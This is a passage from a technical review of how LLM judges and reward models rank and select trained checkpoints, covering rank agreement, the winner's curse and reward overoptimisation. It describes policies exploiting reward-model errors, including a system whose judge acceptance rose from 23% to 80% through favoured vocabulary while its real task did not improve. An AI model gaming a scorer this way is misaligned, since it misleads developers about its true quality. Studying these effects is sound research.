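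They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the five labels, reached 0.83, which means it put roughly 91% of the 1,953 pairs in the same order as people did and about 170 in the opposite order. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters tied with GPT-4o for second, at 0.82. Reward models learn from single comparisons, so it wasn't certain that they would rank systems well.

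These figures are slightly optimistic because they are the best each model achieved over several prompts and several ways of combining scores. The type of judgement requested mattered nearly as much as the choice of language model. Asking for a numerical or verbal grade generally produced better rankings than asking for a comparison with the fixed model, although GPT-4o was an exception. This goes against common advice to prefer comparisons. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, by Gao, Liu and colleagues, divides an automatic ranking into four parts: the prompts, the judging model, the type of judgement and the method of combining verdicts. Validating a judge tests only one combination of these, so a developer should keep using the combination that was validated.

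Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests judges on individual comparisons, and found that judges who did better on it were not always better at ranking systems. They attribute this to how a judge's errors are distributed across systems. A judge with a bias toward one system can rank that system far from its correct place while making few errors about the others.

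The problem persists with more recent judges. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five of them compare pairs of responses from 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems. Unlike the *JuStRank* team, they had a human vote on every pair the judges saw, so a difference in prompts can't explain any disagreement between judges and people. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. One of their preregistered hypotheses was that the judges' median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

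| Judge | Agreement on single votes (kappa) | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs of systems in the wrong order, of 36 | Clear human preferences not recovered, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

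Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The values are low partly because the judges could declare ties, whereas the researchers had removed every battle that the human voter called a tie. Still, two judges with a kappa of 0.3 or less put only two pairs of systems in the wrong order.

The last column, which bears on the attenuation formula, covers 23 pairs of systems where people favoured one side by at least 60 to 40. Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles to find how many were needed to identify the system people preferred at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 battles for 22 of the 23 pairs, whereas human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. Where these judges shared the voters' general preference, their verdicts were less noisy than a single person's vote.

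For the other three judges, even the largest samples often didn't identify the better system. On 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, the judge's win-rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it for a sample of that size to settle. The rankings alone would not have exposed a bias, because every judge's tau was within the range that random errors at the same rate would produce. With only nine systems, a few misplaced pairs can come from bias or from bad luck. Only grouping the results by the systems' makers showed that the judges consistently favored some makers' systems over others.

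A developer could not have picked the best judges by reputation, because the two cheap models at the top agreed with voters more closely than the larger Claude models did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may weigh correctness more heavily than casual voters do, but they didn't test this, and a judge that agrees with voters isn't necessarily right. Luna did poorly, possibly because its reasoning was switched off. The researchers also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for reasons they describe as logistical.

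How well judges agree with people also depends on the subject matter. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared judges with human panels on marketing ideas and found rank correlations that were typically 0.35 or lower and varied with the judge and the type of prompt. It advises against using judges to select models for such work. A judge that does well on general chat prompts therefore needs testing again before it is used to select a model for a specialised task.

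One remedy is to estimate a judge's errors from a small set of human labels and adjust the win-rates accordingly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena data with judges including GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used a random 10% of the data for calibration, repeated the split 100 times and found that the correction brought the average bias in win-rates closer to zero. Without the correction, the judges' verdicts distorted both the models' win-rates and their ranking.

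### Reward models that rank well and reward models that train well

A project may use the same reward model to supply the training reward and to rank the finished candidates. Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and had people compare the results. They found that supplying the training reward requires different strengths from ranking candidates.

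The researchers used the same training procedure for all nine. They took 8,000 prompts and sampled 16 responses to each from the original Llama model. Each reward model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response in a training pair. The rejected response came from a randomly chosen place in the reward model's ranking, the same place for every reward model. The researchers then trained one policy with DPO on each set of pairs and put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with three untrained models for comparison. They collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models.

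The first two columns of figures below come from the earlier test on 16,038 votes about other models. The last column gives the Arena score, on an Elo-like scale, of the policy trained with each reward model.

| Reward model | Agreement with single votes | Spearman correlation with human ranking of 20 models | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
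| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly lower than the original Llama model they started from, which scored 1178. A reward model's agreement with single votes was the best predictor of its trained policy's score, while its ability to rank the 20 models predicted almost nothing about that score. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the models best but trained one of the weakest policies, and OffsetBias ranked them worst but trained one of the better ones.

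Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts the outcome of training better than ranking does because accuracy is measured pair by pair, while a ranking averages over many comparisons. That makes sense, since training depends on the reward model's choice among responses to one prompt, without such averaging. They also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance. They argue that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

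Frick and colleagues compared only nine policies. The best overall correlation they report is 0.77, and with so few policies a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also used only one base model and only DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses and so gives the policy less chance to exploit the reward than PPO does.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) extended this work to PPO and best-of-n sampling. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas a reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. They evaluated more than 100 reward models and found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results.

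The benchmark helped in choosing a reward model for PPO but was not sufficient. Results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored well. Malik and colleagues therefore warn against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model. Family seems to have mattered less in the DPO experiment, where a reward model from the InternLM2 family was used to train the third-best version of Llama.

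Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a developer divides every score by 100, the order of the responses and the accuracy stay the same. But if the KL coefficient is unchanged, the KL penalty carries 100 times as much weight relative to the reward, and PPO will hardly change the policy. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues (2025), among others, on the need to examine the distribution of a reward model's scores as well as its accuracy. Their own benchmark includes a test of this kind, which uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones.

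Dividing every score by 100 would not affect which policy is selected, because all the candidates' average scores would shrink by the same factor. So a developer who wants a selector should test how well it ranks policies, instead of relying on its accuracy on single comparisons or its success as a training reward.

### Candidates that are nearly alike

Almost all the rankings above cover models of very different quality, and that alone can produce a high correlation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes this criticism of the judges used in search engine research. Adding systems of varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. Yet practitioners usually want to compare a few strong systems or variants of a single one.

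Suppose a selector's win-rate for each policy equals the human win-rate plus a bias that varies across policies with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the policies' human win-rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation between the selector's win-rates and the human ones is 0.98. If the candidates are checkpoints whose human win-rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected correlation falls to 0.32. The selector would order two policies 10 points apart correctly about 99% of the time, but two checkpoints 1 point apart only 59% of the time.

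The value of a simulated ranking depends on how widely the candidates differ. Even a mediocre selector could discard the worst settings in the hyperparameter grid that Mahadik and colleagues tested. But the Arena scores of the nine policies that Frick and colleagues trained lay within 44 points of each other, which gives the best a win-rate of about 56% against the worst. With a selector that had 65% agreement and no bias, the measured win-rate would be about 52%. Human raters also had trouble separating these policies. After about 2,000 battles per model, each Arena score still had a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

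The calculation may underestimate the correlation, because it assumes that a selector's biases vary as much among checkpoints as among unrelated models. Checkpoints from one run share most of their vocabulary, formatting and knowledge, so a selector that marks one down for some feature will probably mark the others down for it too. If differences in bias shrink along with differences in quality, the correlation stays high.

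Preference training, however, tends to change the features that sway judges. Dubois and colleagues found that choosing the best of 16 responses by reward raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Their human annotators preferred the longer response 62% of the time and their simulated annotators 64%, so length bias would have caused little difference between the two rankings. It would cause a larger difference if the selector favored length more than people do.

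Settling this question would require people and selectors to rank the same checkpoints from a single training run. Frick and colleagues came close, since they used votes from thousands of people to rank nine policies that shared a base model, prompts and a training algorithm. But they used the votes to find out which reward models train good policies, and did not test whether a judge would have ranked the nine in the same order.

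## Selecting with the reward the model was trained on

A checkpoint can score too high on the reward it was trained on because the test prompts happened to suit it, or because training taught it to write responses that the reward model overrates.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a checkpoint's score is its true quality X plus a random error Z that has nothing to do with quality. The checkpoint with the highest score is probably both good and lucky, so its score overstates its quality. This is the winner's curse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its size for the case where X and Z are both normally distributed:

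expected quality at score s = mean(X) + (s − mean(X) − mean(Z)) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The last factor is the share of a candidate's lead that reflects real quality. It is the slope from regressing quality on score, which equals their covariance, Var(X), divided by the variance of the score, Var(X) + Var(Z). Gao and colleagues also prove that the formula is nearly right when the error isn't normal but stays within narrow limits.

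If ten checkpoints have true win-rates with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer measures each with a standard error of 1.75 points (roughly what 800 prompts give for a win-rate near 50%), the measured win-rates have a standard deviation of 2.66 points. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears 4.1 points better than the average checkpoint. Only 57% of that lead, or 2.3 points, is real.

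With error-free measurement, the developer would have picked a checkpoint 3.1 points above average, so they still get three quarters of the available gain. Selection works less well when the candidates are closer in quality. If their true win-rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner appears to be 3.1 points above average but is only 0.8 points above.

Testing the winner separately corrects its score but doesn't improve the choice, whereas testing every candidate on more prompts improves both. Random error can't make selection harmful on average, because the share of a lead that reflects real quality is never negative, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues use this to rule out random error as the whole explanation of overoptimisation. If it were, true quality would never fall while the proxy reward rose, but in their experiments it did.

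### How much pressure the choice adds

Choosing one policy out of K is a mild form of optimisation. A mixture that picks one of the K candidates at random for every response uses the chosen policy one time in K, so it gives each response at least 1/K of the probability that the chosen policy gives it. The log of the ratio of the chosen policy's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most log K. The KL distance of the chosen policy from the mixture is the average of this log ratio, so it is also at most log K, which is 3.0 nats for 20 candidates and 5.6 for 270.

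*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a bound that converts this distance into a limit on the gain in reward. If the options have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, a choice at a given KL distance from a blind choice gains at most σ × √(2 × KL) on average. With ten candidates and a σ of 2 points, the limit is 4.3 points. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the same limit applies to the average loss from a selector that ranks the candidates backwards.

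When the candidates are all of similar quality, a bad selector can do little damage. Most of the optimization of the reward happens earlier, during hundreds of training updates that each push towards a higher score. Selection is risky when some candidates have learned to exploit the reward and others have not, because this makes σ large and can lead the selector to prefer the wrong ones.

A policy that stays close to the starting policy can still be more overrated than one that moves further away. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three outputs of equal true value, one of which the proxy scores a point too high. A starting policy that produces each output a third of the time is overrated by 0.33 on average. One changed policy moves 0.280 nats away, mostly towards an output that the proxy scores correctly, and its overrating falls to 0.15.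 Another moves only 0.013 nats, towards the output scored too high, and its overrating rises to 0.40.

Wahi also shows that moving a given KL distance can change the proxy's average error by at most M × √(KL/2), where M is the width of the range its errors lie in. With eight or more candidates, log K is large enough for this limit to exceed M. The average can't change by more than M anyway, so the limit adds no information in that case.

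A nat of KL distance represents different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A selection step of 3 nats may therefore have a larger effect than 3 nats of PPO.

### What happens to true quality as training continues

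Tracking true quality through training would require many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues simulated the humans. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, the score they treated as true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO (mostly without a KL penalty) or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

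The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold reward under PPO follows

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. A higher α means faster improvement, and a higher β means that the proxy loses its value as a guide sooner. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n the law is R(d) = d × (α − βd). The team settled on that form after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then found that it predicted results for n up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

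The peak under PPO follows from setting the slope to zero. The derivative of R is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gold reward peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at that point is βd. It falls to zero when log d = α/β, where d is always e (about 2.7) times as large and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2. The gold reward peaks at d = e², about 7.4, and its gain falls back to zero at d = e³, about 20.1. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, so in the table it rises by 0.6 for each unit of d.

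| d | KL distance (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.4 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 4.4 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 7.2 | 1.24 |
| 16 | 256 | 9.6 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 400 | 12.0 | 0.02 |

If these are six checkpoints from one run, a selector that follows the proxy takes the last one, which is barely better than the starting policy. Picking at random would do much better, with an average gold reward of 0.95. Purely random errors can't make selection by the proxy worse than picking at random. But the developer doesn't need to find the exact peak, because every checkpoint between d = 4 and d = 12 keeps more than four fifths of the best possible gain.

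With larger proxies, gold reward began to decline later. In the PPO runs, α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example would move the peak from 7.4 to 20.1, the distance at which the weaker proxy's gain in gold reward had fallen back to zero. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

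A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold reward. Policies at the same KL distance from the initial policy had the same gold reward whatever the coefficient, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. But at equal distances, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy rewards, so comparing runs with different coefficients by the training reward would wrongly favour the penalised runs. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the hyperparameters.

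Retraining the reward model during the run should help more. Under the same law, dividing the distance into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. In the example, two stages would give a gain of 2.8 at d = 20.1, where a single reward model gave none. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. The result is consistent with Meta's experience with Llama 2, whose developers kept retraining their reward models and saw no sign of overoptimisation.

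### Why fresh prompts do not help

As in *PragReST*, testing on new prompts guards against memorised answers but not against a habit that the scorer overrates. A policy's average score is X + B + Z, where X is its true quality, B is the average amount by which the reward model overrates its responses, and Z is luck with the prompts. Using more prompts shrinks only Z. Training raised X and B together because the reward reflected only their sum.

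Gao and colleagues explain how B can grow without limit. Suppose the reward model learns to reward length because longer answers are always better in its training examples. Beyond the lengths in those examples, extra length doesn't help the reader, but the reward keeps rising. In other experiments with InstructGPT, the researchers saw optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

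Wahi cites a production system whose developer revised a prompt instead of training a model. After one revision, the share of explanations that a judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system had started using vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. Its precision at finding defects, which was the actual task, did not change. The system would use the same vocabulary on new cases, so testing it on them with the same judge would also have shown a higher acceptance rate.

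The gold reward in the Gao experiments has a similar weakness, since it is itself a reward model. One sample question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 responses. From 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward and a much lower gold reward. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold reward also scored higher than the sponge (0.55 against 0.48), although most people would prefer the sponge.

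The experiments therefore measure how far a proxy departs from the reward model it was trained to copy, but not how well that reward model matches human preferences. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the simulated setting might differ from the real one. If a proxy shares more errors with a gold reward model than with human raters, quality as judged by people could begin to decline earlier than it does in the simulation.

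### AlpacaFarm's direct test

Dubois and colleagues measured both gaps in AlpacaFarm, the simulator whose rankings of methods closely matched human rankings. They trained reward models on crowdworkers' comparisons, optimised policies against them and had people judge the results. As the proxy reward rose, human win-rates rose up to a point and then fell. They measured the proxy reward on the evaluation instructions, which were not used in training, so it kept rising even on new prompts while people liked the responses less.

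PPO usually peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps and then declined, with both human and simulated preferences. A developer who trusted the training reward, or simply kept the last checkpoint, would have trained for at least about five times as many steps as needed. Response length would not have been a reliable warning sign. With human preferences, the average response grew from 278 characters before PPO to 683 after 40 steps, then shrank to 496 by step 200.

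In the simulated runs, the same panel of 13 simulated annotators supplied both the training labels and the evaluation verdicts, except that the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. According to the panel, PPO training on these labels raised the model's win-rate against Davinci003 from 36.7% to 46.8%. Human raters put the win-rate at 44% before PPO and 43% after.

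The 10-point gain that the panel measured did not appear in the human ratings. Each human win-rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which puts the change between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 3 or 4. That range is too wide to show that PPO did harm, but it rules out a gain of 10. People judged the checkpoint from step 40, which was the best PPO checkpoint in simulation rather than an overtrained policy from the end of the run, so stopping at the simulated peak did not prevent the discrepancy.

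Simulated win-rates could reveal when the policy exploited the reward model's errors in copying the panel, which is why they also fell when training went on too long. But they could not reveal when the policy exploited differences between the panel's preferences and human preferences, because the panel's judgments were the standard.

Overoptimisation did not appear in a simpler simulator that used one GPT-4 prompt both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the policies. Win-rates kept rising with the proxy reward, so a developer working only with that simulator would have concluded that more optimisation was always better. The simulator also ranked best-of-1024 well ahead of PPO, whereas human evaluation had ranked PPO first.

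Circular evaluation doesn't explain all of this. The GPT-4 prompt gave far more consistent labels than people did, so the reward model had an easier pattern to learn and probably made fewer mistakes that a policy could exploit. In tests that varied each part of the simulator separately, random label flips accounted for most of the overoptimisation. The simulator's 13 annotators showed no overoptimisation in a best-of-n test without flipped labels, and the smallest share of flips that produced it was 25%. Human raters also gave the policy trained on the GPT-4 labels a win-rate of 50%, about 6 points above the starting model.

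But that policy came from step 30. Dubois and colleagues reported no human win-rates for later checkpoints from the GPT-4 run, so nobody knows whether people would have seen a decline that did not show up in the GPT-4 evaluations. The result does show that training on simulated preferences can produce a model that people judge to be better, and that the lack of a peak in the GPT-4 evaluations was no reason to train for longer.

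The injected noise may also explain part of the failure to please people, rather than the panel's preferences, because training on labels that are wrong a quarter of the time would weaken most reward models. All the policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and answered fairly simple, single-turn instructions, and a small group of crowdworkers provided the human judgments. The experiment dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest judge available. It is good evidence that a gain with simulated raters can fail to carry over to human raters, but it gives little basis for estimating how often this happens with current models.

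### Training without a separate reward model

Methods such as DPO show the same rise and fall, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with a different function of the same quantity. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven values of β, here the KL coefficient, and compared the final checkpoints and four earlier ones by their win-rates against the summaries in the dataset.

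Under all three methods, win-rates rose and then fell as KL distance increased. With weak KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. IPO was the most robust, with little or no decline at the largest size. The PPO law from Gao and colleagues fitted the win-rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results don't single out that law.

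The usual training statistics were not useful for predicting the decline in win-rates. Rafailov and colleagues compared win-rates with the training loss and with how accurately the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), picked the preferred response. They found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak one for IPO, but only because larger models had both higher win-rates and better training statistics, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Penalising length did not prevent the decline.

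Scoring a checkpoint's own responses with its implicit reward would be even worse. By definition, the average of this reward over responses sampled from the policy is β times the policy's KL distance from the reference. Scoring every checkpoint in a run this way would therefore select the one that had moved furthest from the reference, whether or not its responses had improved.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the preference data doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to unrated responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference policy gives those two responses equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and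 gives the unrated third response 98%. With real prompts, almost every possible response is unrated.

All the win-rates in this study come from GPT-4's judgments, so the peaks are the points at which GPT-4 began to prefer earlier checkpoints. Human raters might place them elsewhere. But GPT-4 was not used to train the policies, so this study avoids the circularity of the AlpacaFarm runs.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

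A reward model knows about people's preferences only what its training comparisons contain. Aouad and colleagues use this to limit the true gain from optimising against it. In their model, each possible response has a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. With M comparisons and a given KL distance from a policy that knows nothing of the rewards, the average gain is at most

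σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Up to a point, a larger KL distance allows a larger gain. Beyond that point, the number of comparisons limits the gain, and increasing the distance further can only add exploitation. This limit applies to every method of using the comparisons, with or without a reward model, so it also applies to a developer who trains policies on the comparisons and then selects among them with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. Selection can help the developer reach the limit, but only new information about what people prefer can raise it.

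The limit rises very slowly with more data. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they increased n in best-of-n sampling up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. These peaks rose almost exactly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only about 40% over this range.

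The fit explained 97 to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy's results nearly as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiment also used a simulated gold reward, and it replaced reinforcement learning with best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates an ideal KL-penalised policy.

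When a developer chooses a checkpoint, its KL distance should grow in proportion to log(pM). The developer can use this rule to judge how much further training can go with more data, but not where to stop a particular run, because p is unknown and real rewards may not be normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have, so their curve shows the gain available to someone who already knows when to stop.

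### Held-out checks that fail to warn

Developers often test a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from its training. High accuracy doesn't establish that the model is safe to optimise against, though it is easy to mistake it for that. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) used simulated robots to test how much protection high accuracy gives when a planner optimises against the model. Their planner usually sampled 256 plans close to those of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, scored them with a reward model trained on preference labels, and executed an average of the plans weighted towards the highest scores. A temperature setting controlled the strength of this weighting.

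Harder search lowered the true return by up to 76%, while the reward models' held-out accuracy stayed between 75% and 97%. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer. One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing which clip was better, and the preferences they expressed matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none of the 20 with hard search, although the copied policy the planner started from had succeeded in 10 out of 10.

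The plans favoured by a strong search may not resemble the pairs on which the reward model trained, even though held-out pairs do. Bakshi and Bose quantify this for a planner that weights each plan by exp(η × learned return), where η is the strength of the search. As η rises, the weighted average of true return changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and learned return under the same weights. That average therefore peaks where the reward model stops ranking the favoured plans correctly, however accurate it remains on other pairs.

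The optimal policy under KL-penalised RLHF has the same exponential form, with 1/β in place of η, so the argument also applies to language models. As β falls, true quality keeps improving only while the reward correlates positively with quality among the policy's current responses. A validation set built from the SFT model's responses can't test this correlation for a checkpoint far from the SFT model.

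Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. Validation loss would therefore help a developer choose between two reward models before training a language model with one of them, but it doesn't show at which checkpoint the chosen reward model has stopped being a good guide.

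Bakshi and Bose also tried a check on the planner's own plans. They ranked 100 pairs of them by true return, estimated how much the reward model's errors varied from plan to plan, and limited the search accordingly. On the drawer task and one other, this prevented the collapse, but the planner still got only 86 to 94% of the return of the copied policy it started from. A developer choosing among checkpoints would instead need people to compare pairs of responses from each late checkpoint, and could then see whether the reward model agrees with them. This check cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with those people.

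## Whether a separate judge removes the circularity

A scorer not used in training, such as Claude 2 in the self-rewarding experiments, may still share some of the training reward's errors. If it does, both will overrate a policy that has learned to exploit those shared errors.

### How much exploited error a second scorer credits

Suppose the training reward gives each response its true quality X plus an error Z1, and the selector gives it X plus an error Z2. The errors are jointly normal with equal variance, and their correlation is ρ. If training moves the policy towards responses with a higher Z1, without regard to Z2, the average Z2 rises by ρ times as much. So

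change in selector's score = change in X + ρ × change in Z1

Suppose that between two checkpoints true quality falls by 0.5 while the exploited error rises by 2, so the training reward rises by 1.5. With ρ = 0.5, the selector's score rises by 0.5, and the developer picks the worse checkpoint. With ρ = 0.2, the score falls by 0.1, and the developer rejects that checkpoint. The choice changes at ρ = 0.25, which is the loss in quality divided by the gain in error. If the selector's errors are twice as large as the training reward's, its score includes twice as much of the exploited error at any given ρ, so the threshold halves to 0.125.

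Even a low correlation can be costly when training has gone far. In the earlier example of overoptimisation, the gold reward at distance d was d × (0.6 − 0.2 log d) and the proxy reward was 0.6d, so the exploited error was 0.2 × d × log d. A selector that credits a share ρ of that error gives each checkpoint a score of

d × (0.6 − 0.2 × (1 − ρ) × log d)

This is the gold-reward curve with a smaller β, so it peaks later.

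| ρ | Distance d of the top-scoring checkpoint | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | 10.3 | 1.37 |
| 0.2 | 15.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.1 does little harm, but at 0.25 the developer ends up with a checkpoint no better than the starting policy. The exact figures depend on the example's α and β and on ρ staying constant throughout the run.

### Splitting the preference data

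The easiest way to get a second scorer is to train one on comparisons that the first never used. Bai and colleagues did this in Anthropic's split-half experiment, mentioned earlier and reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They used policies and held-out reward models in seven sizes each, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

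The two scores agreed closely early in training but eventually diverged in every case, with the held-out model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. The held-out models therefore detected at least some of the exploitation.

In the correlated-error model, the gap between the two scores grows by (1 − ρ) times the exploited error. A gap of 1 means an exploited error of 1 if ρ is 0, but 2 if ρ is 0.5. The gap is a useful warning, but it understates the problem. Two scorers with identical errors would show no gap. Bai and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way.

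In one of the researchers' own examples, two responses addressed how US presidential elections work. One admitted that it didn't know, while the other claimed to have searched Google and gave a polished account with subtle errors. The researchers considered the honest response better, but their reward models strongly preferred the other. The researchers had written this example by hand, and they suggest that the reward models did badly because those models had been trained only on model-generated text. Both halves of the data had that limitation, so a held-out model would probably have made the same mistake.

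A reward model's error has two parts. One comes from misleading patterns shared by all the comparisons, and the other is chance error from fitting a particular sample. Training two models on separate parts of the data makes only their chance errors independent. If the two parts of the error have equal variance, the correlation ρ between the models' errors is 0.5. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind shrinks the chance error, which reduces the total error but raises ρ. Meta's second reward model for Llama 2 had a similar weakness, since it probably shared some public training data with the first.

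The size of the gap also varies between datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the split-data test with best-of-n sampling in place of training. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the two reward models diverged only at high n. On SHP, a collection of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, they began to diverge at about n = 4. The test can't show whether the gap on HH-RLHF was small because there was little error to exploit or because both reward models had the same errors.

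### Ensembles and panels

A developer can also train against several reward models at once, in the hope that when one overrates a response, the others will not. Suppose k reward models have errors with equal variance and pairwise correlation r. Their average error has (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of a single model's error. With r = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than about 29%.

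Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, report a much better result than that ceiling might suggest. They trained reward models of 44 million parameters on data with 25% label noise and ran PPO against ensembles of them for 10,000 steps. Performance stayed close to its peak, and they concluded that ensembling removed the need for early stopping. The benefit also held with 35% label noise.

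In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that optimising a policy against one reward model might not improve its score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members differed in pretraining runs and not just fine-tuning seeds. But some exploits still worked because all the members made similar errors.

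The kind of error in the data may explain the difference. Random label noise doesn't push reward models toward any particular error, so each may make different ones. But if the training data usually favors longer answers, every model in the ensemble can learn to overrate length.

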